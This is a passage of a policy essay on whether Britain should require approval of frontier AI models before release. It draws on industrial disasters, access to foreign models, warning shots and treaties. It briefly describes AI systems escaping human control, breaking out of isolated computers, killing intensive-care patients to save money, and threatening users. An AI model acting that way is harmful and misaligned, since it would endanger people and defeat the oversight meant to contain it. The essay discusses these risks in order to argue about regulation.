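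They do overlap, but the committee wanted British statutes and Burnham was describing an international agreement. He hoped to reach this "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. AISI was to publish proposed standards first. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the proposals had come partly from his conversations with the companies, including Anthropic. Those conversations may well make the proposals acceptable to the companies, but they do not bind anyone.

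At home he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also announced reviews of the DWP attack and of every department's cyber defences, but no AI bill. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and protecting public services.

### The argument from access

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent testing of advanced models before release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared it with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that he opposed a British law requiring such tests.

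Reynolds argued that a British law could do little to slow AI development, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models. Reynolds added that if Britain made its own demands, it might lose access to those models and so lose its best means of defending itself.

The second point is serious because a country that gets the best models months late may be less safe. In two government pilot projects, AI found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and attackers use AI to look for the same weaknesses. Oil platforms such as Piper Alpha and chemical works did not pose this problem, because when HSE shut one down, the others did not become more dangerous.

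However, Reynolds conflated laws meant to slow AI development with very different laws that require a test before release. AISI was already testing several companies' models by agreement. Making those tests compulsory would add little work for a company that already cooperates, although it might add delay and the risk of a bad result.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, provides some evidence on how often regulation keeps models out of Britain. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of these releases in Britain, or about 26 models, and 11% in the European Union. Smith used these figures to argue that regulation was already limiting Britain's access to models.

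Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on a standard index of capabilities. The EU waited for such a model once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European software developers could use the model from the first day. Delays became less common over the years, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Britain or the EU.

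Regulation seems to have caused most of the delays; the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases they found across the two markets to it. But the main cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Britain and the EU have very similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays, probably because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain what it required. This suggests that a clear and prompt regulator can limit delays.

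The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for just ten months of the period and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The Act also lets developers release models without waiting for approval, whereas a British law that required acceptance would make them wait. A wait as long as tower block developers have faced at the second gateway would be a very long time in AI. The figures are therefore evidence against the fear that any regulation at all will drive models away, but they provide little evidence about the effects of an approval regime.

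Before Burnham took office, and without any British law to provoke it, the Trump administration used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the version of Mythos it had offered to selected organisations. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), lawyers noted that this was the first time a government had enforced export controls against the use of a running model rather than against shipments of chips or copies of a model. Anyone who uses a model over the internet can lose access overnight because of a decision in another country. The Centre for the Governance of AI thought that American security policy might now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

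Ministers could conclude from this that, because access is fragile, they would be wise not to annoy the companies or the White House. They could also conclude that giving up a safety law would not make access reliable if Washington can cut Britain off whatever Britain does.

### Whether access explains the missing law

The access argument explains the government's position in December 2026 fairly well. Ministers were willing to legislate on incident reports and on the security of British hospitals and power companies, which carried little risk. They refused to require tests before release, which might have led a foreign company to leave Britain out, as the operator of one drilling rig had done in the 1990s.

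Fear of losing access to the technology does not explain the earlier years well. Ministers did not give access as a main reason for delay in 2025. Their wish to stay in step with Washington is related, but a government can worry about an ally's opinion without fearing that it will lose the technology. Lloyd gave a different reason in September. In October the same government proposed a clause that, if Smith is right, gives it power over the companies Reynolds did not want to upset.

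The United States is a better test of whether fear of losing access to AI models is the main obstacle to an approval law. It cannot lose access to its own companies' models by regulating them, and it has the legal authority over OpenAI and Anthropic that Britain lacks. Yet it has not passed an approval law, so there must be at least one other obstacle there. Plausible ones include the absence of a disaster, lobbying and immature tests, all of which also apply in Britain.

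Concern about access and the lack of a disaster can also both help explain Britain's response, because a disaster changes how much a government will give up for safety. In 1980 ministers had a reasonable argument against moving offshore safety to HSE, but they dropped it after Piper Alpha killed 167 people. If a foreign AI model killed that many people in Britain, ministers would probably worry less about offending its developer.

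Britain would have less power over an AI developer than it had over Occidental. Occidental could not move its oilfield out of British waters, so it had to accept British terms or stop producing. An AI developer can withdraw its service from Britain in a day and keep selling it everywhere else. Britain has the most power over work done inside the country, such as Google DeepMind's research in London. A rule on testing and containment would apply there whether or not the company wanted to sell its models to British customers, though Google could move some of the work abroad.

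## The argument over waiting for an AI disaster

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of an AI company told him that governments would not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Gardels reports in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the executive considered this the best case. In the worse case, governments never step in and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe follows. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks a Chernobyl-style disaster is only a matter of time. Hinton repeated the warning two weeks later, according to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

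The executive's prediction fits the older industries fairly well, since existing companies mostly came under approval regimes only after many deaths. But he may be too optimistic about what a disaster would achieve. Flixborough led to safety reports that didn't need anyone's acceptance, and the United States still had no offshore safety case regime more than ten years after Deepwater Horizon.

Chernobyl is also an odd example, because it can't explain why British reactors need approval. Britain had been licensing reactors for 26 years when the disaster happened in 1986. In 2024, Russell drew a different lesson from the disaster, saying it "ended up wiping out the global nuclear industry" (quoted in ITU's *AI Governance Day*). That is an exaggeration, because France, Japan and South Korea went on opening reactors. But if he is even partly right, AI companies have a selfish reason to want regulation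 early, since the public might respond to a catastrophe by turning against the whole industry.

### Russell's case for acting now

Russell does not want to wait for a disaster. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), he calls it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble with everyone's lives. He believes the heads of the main companies would like to slow down, but that any who did so alone would fall behind competitors and lose their jobs, so only a government can make them all slow down together.

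In 2023 Stuart Russell proposed that governments ban certain behaviours by AI systems, according to Fortune (2023). He has since asked them to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of harm, as NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports. A developer would have to show that its system met the limit before releasing it, much as a builder needs an inspection before people can use a building. For human extinction, Russell suggests a limit of perhaps one chance in 100 million a year. Companies reply that they don't know how to show that their systems meet such a limit. Russell answers that nobody would accept that excuse from the operator of a nuclear power station.

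This is the principle behind a safety case, and the reply about power stations is good. But the limit would be very hard to apply, because AI developers have no failure records from which to calculate so small a risk. Until they found another convincing way to show that the risk was that low, a limit of one in 100 million would amount to a ban. Russell might accept that, but politicians should understand it before voting for a licensing law.

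### Whether people would recognise a warning

People who work on AI safety often talk about "warning shots", events alarming enough to show that something worse could happen but mild enough to leave time to prevent it. Some of them hope for one. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development find this hope callous and mistaken. In their view, an event changes people's minds only if they already have some idea what it would mean, recognise it quickly and know what to do next.

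In one hypothetical disaster, an AI system that runs intensive care equipment kills several thousand patients to save money and reduce suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, most of the public would have lost interest, and some would not believe it.

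The Hugging Face break-in gives this view some support. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a reader who had followed the arguments for years and found them intellectually convincing, but properly felt the danger only after that incident. Even this well-prepared reader needed an event, so the story also supports people who think something has to happen first.

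British and American history suggests that only a few people may need to be prepared. Before Flixborough, hardly anyone outside the government and the industry had thought about hazard surveys, and officials and a few legislators, not the American public, saw what the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths implied. Critics of the campaigners similarly advise keeping proposals ready and building relationships with policymakers for the moments when policymakers pay attention. Another critic thinks that accidents matter mostly to engineers, who learn from them how systems fail, and that governments do not need persuading that safety is important. That may be true of aircraft, which already have strong regulators, but it is less true of an industry that has no regulator yet.

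Even a recognised warning can lead people to the wrong remedy. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could then argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. The supplement points out that COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. British ministers first responded to Piper Alpha by requiring pipeline valves and to Grenfell by banning combustible cladding. These rules were sensible, but the broader reforms came only because it was Cullen's and Hackitt's job to ask what else was wrong.

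### Whether AI threatens the politicians themselves

Some people think Piper Alpha is the wrong comparison. Ministers could delay action on offshore safety because they did not work on oil platforms, and only public outcry forced them to act. An AI system that escaped human control could kill ministers along with everyone else, or take away their power. On this view, ministers who understand this will treat the risk like a possible war, without needing to see a catastrophe first. The usual example is nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments understood before anyone had exploded one.

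The atomic bomb is a mixed example, because the first governments to understand it raced to build it. Britain passed its Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the year after Hiroshima. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but never agreed on the details. Fear for their own security made governments act quickly, but often without restraint.

A better example may be the summer of 1858, when sewage in the Thames smelled so bad that MPs could hardly bear to work beside it. Within weeks they passed a law to get London's main sewers built, although cholera had killed tens of thousands of Londoners over the previous decades without getting the work started. The MPs evidently acted faster once they suffered too. But they could smell the river, while today's MPs know about the danger from AI mostly through arguments.

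Critics of the theory similarly object that most people's beliefs are largely emotional and change when something visceral happens, so politicians will not work out the danger by logic. One critic adds that vivid, realistic stories about AI going wrong could have the same effect as a real experience.

Late in 2026, Burnham took AISI's warning seriously, yet within a week his business secretary opposed compulsory testing. Understanding the danger did not immediately produce a law in Britain, but a week is too short to say how ministers will act on what they now know, so these events do not settle the argument.

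### When disasters led to treaties

Chernobyl had more effect than other famous events. Within five months of the explosion, countries had agreed two binding treaties, one on warning others about a nuclear accident and one on helping afterwards. The fallout spread across much of Europe, and Britain restricted sales of sheep from some upland farms, the last of them until 2012.

| Event | Serious harm across borders | International body ready | Cause agreed | Result |
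|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | Yes | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding treaties in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | Yes | Yes | Non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Weak treaty agreed in 2025, without the United States |

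Comparisons of these cases suggest two conditions beyond those in the table. Governments' interests have to align, and someone needs a workable remedy. Both conditions held for the ozone treaty. Scientists had warned about the chemicals since 1974, and by the mid-1980s the manufacturer DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit, so it dropped its opposition. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency could draft treaties at once, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on who would convene the negotiations.

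The comparison is only a rough guide. Researchers picked these cases because they are well known, and five conditions can be made to fit almost any handful of events. Countries also agreed treaties on Antarctica and outer space without waiting for a disaster. Still, if the conditions are about right, an AI disaster would meet few of them today. AISI and its American counterpart test models, but no international body has the expertise and is also trusted by the US and Chinese governments. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact could help more by creating such a body than by stating principles, because the body would be ready when something went wrong.

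### The case for waiting for evidence

The main argument for delay is that governments may regulate the wrong thing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold.

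Others point to the lack of evidence. Seventeen researchers wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments commit to strong measures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe mean little because there is no past data to check them against. If evidence improves every year, a law written later should be better.

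The British record partly supports this argument. After the Sea Gem sank, detailed offshore rules took years to write and still did not address what went wrong on Piper Alpha. But early rules do not always last. Officials later relaxed many controls on genetic manipulation, and little evidence suggests that the early caution did lasting damage to British biology.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting will not by itself produce the evidence, because AI companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and often depend on the industry for money. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions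 before the launch that destroyed it.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They found that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it makes process rules more urgent, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering models, assessing risks,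 protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and Britain had fully adopted one, by setting up its AI institute.

The history of chemical works strongly supports them. A duty to notify would have cost companies very little in 1970 and given officials the list of dangerous sites they lacked after Flixborough, whatever they later decided about licensing. The two camps also disagree less than they appear to. Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen researchers, went on to help lead the group whose advice shaped California's SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

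A safety case requirement can be a process rule or a substantive one. Requiring an operator to write a safety case and send it to a regulator, as chemical works must, is a process rule. The rule becomes substantive if the operator also has to wait for the regulator to accept the case, because the regulator can then stop the activity. The argument about producing evidence therefore supports requiring developers to write safety cases now, but does not settle whether they should also need a regulator's acceptance.

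### Building the regulator first

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course. They oppose licensing now, but want governments to prepare thoroughly enough to regulate well at short notice. Governments would pay for independent audits and better testing, hire many more experts, protect whistleblowers, guard models against theft and require companies to report on their models. This would burden companies only slightly but cost taxpayers a lot. Winter and Bullock think these measures would be worth the money even if each had a 95% chance of being wasted, since AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

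Britain's tower block regulator ran into delays because the law gave it duties before it had the staff to carry them out. By contrast, HSE could take over quickly after Ladbroke Grove because it was already accepting safety cases. Britain is better placed than most countries on regulatory capacity. Winter and Bullock estimate that AISI gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart.

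They also consider the objection that a government with strong powers will be tempted to use or abuse them. So they leave wider emergency powers out of their plan and want elected politicians to supervise the regulator closely.

The more serious weakness of expecting ministers to regulate when the need becomes clear is that somebody has to decide when that is. In 1980 the government had Burgoyne's review and a worked-out proposal for an independent offshore regulator, and chose to leave things as they were. Ministers could likewise use AISI's expertise as a reason to keep studying AI instead of regulating it. Winter and Bullock mention one possible answer, conditional rules that take effect when a stated event happens. Parliament could, for example, require approval once AISI's tests showed that a model could break out of a well-isolated computer system. Ministers could then delay the requirement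 only by repealing the law.

### How an AI disaster could differ from Piper Alpha

Britain was able to learn from Flixborough and Piper Alpha because neither disaster threatened the country's survival. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI much cleverer than people would not make a clumsy first attempt at causing a catastrophe, so humanity might not survive the first one it caused. Any useful warning would have to come from a weaker system.

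Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that survivable AI disasters happen on average once in ten years and unrecoverable ones once in a hundred. The chance that an unrecoverable one comes first is then 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a survivable one comes first and the new law takes as long as the Building Safety Act did after Grenfell, an unrecoverable disaster has about a 5% chance of arriving before the law does. A country that waits for a disaster before legislating therefore has about a 13% chance overall of acting too late. If unrecoverable disasters came once in a million years, the risk would be negligible. Nobody has data on these rates, and they will presumably change as AI becomes more capable.

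*Will there be warning shots?* raises a second problem, which is that engineers may not be able to learn much even from a survivable failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA was able to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking pipe because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. AI companies usually retrain a misbehaving model until it misbehaves less, without finding out exactly why it misbehaved. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the model than to the precautions around it. A developer doesn't need to understand a model's reasoning to find and repair the flaw that let the model get online.

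People may also dispute whether AI was to blame. They still argue about the origin of COVID-19, which made cooperation between the United States and China harder. British experience suggests that a disputed cause matters only if the different explanations call for different laws. The dispute over which pipe failed first at Flixborough made little difference to the law. With AI, one side might blame the model, another a criminal who misused it and a third the victim's poor security. Each explanation would suggest a different remedy, and companies would have good reason to favour the one that left them alone. After Lakanal House, reports of confused evidence gave Eric Pickles a reason for scepticism.

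The developer will probably be foreign, but so were Occidental, an American company, and the Swiss owner of the Seveso plant. Piper Alpha, however, stood in British waters and the Seveso plant stood in Italy, so each government could inspect the site, collect evidence and close it down. A model that harms people in Britain may run in an American data centre. Winter and Bullock expect Europe to learn much less than the United States about the risks of the most advanced models, because most of the companies that develop them are American. Fear of losing access to those models would make British ministers even more cautious.

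### What Britain could prepare beforehand

Drafting a regime in advance would probably be the most useful preparation. Because HSE already had a working model, offshore safety cases became law in less than half the time safety reports had taken after Flixborough, when officials began with almost nothing.

Draft rules for AI would have to specify which developers and activities they cover (including tests inside a company), what a safety case must show, and whether work may continue while the regulator decides. AISI could test the draft with willing developers to see where their arguments fail. Meanwhile, Parliament could give ministers a general power to make the rules, as it did in the Health and Safety at Work Act, and leave technical thresholds to regulations that are easy to update. But granting a power does not guarantee that ministers will use it, as the 1946 power to license atomic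 energy showed.

The argument for reporting near misses rests on the wiring failures at Oxted, which British Rail could keep to itself. An inspector who knew of them might have asked, before the Clapham crash, whether anyone was counting the wires. Both the developers and the victims of an AI incident should have to report it, since OpenAI apparently did not know for about a week what its own models had done. Somebody also has to act on the reports. A burst duct on a Nimrod in 2004 was a warning, but it did not prevent the loss of XV230.

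Britain would also need investigators who can demand evidence. The Sea Gem inquiry had no formal powers, and a prosecution delayed the Southall inquiry. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch avoids both problems. An AI equivalent would also need the power to order a company to preserve the exact version of a model and the records of what it did, since the company can alter or delete both within minutes, a risk rail investigators seldom have to consider.

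Such an order would have little force in California without American help. Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades through an international convention, under which the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation and the country where it was built has the right to take part. Britain could try to negotiate something similar for AI now, while no government has a particular company to protect from blame.
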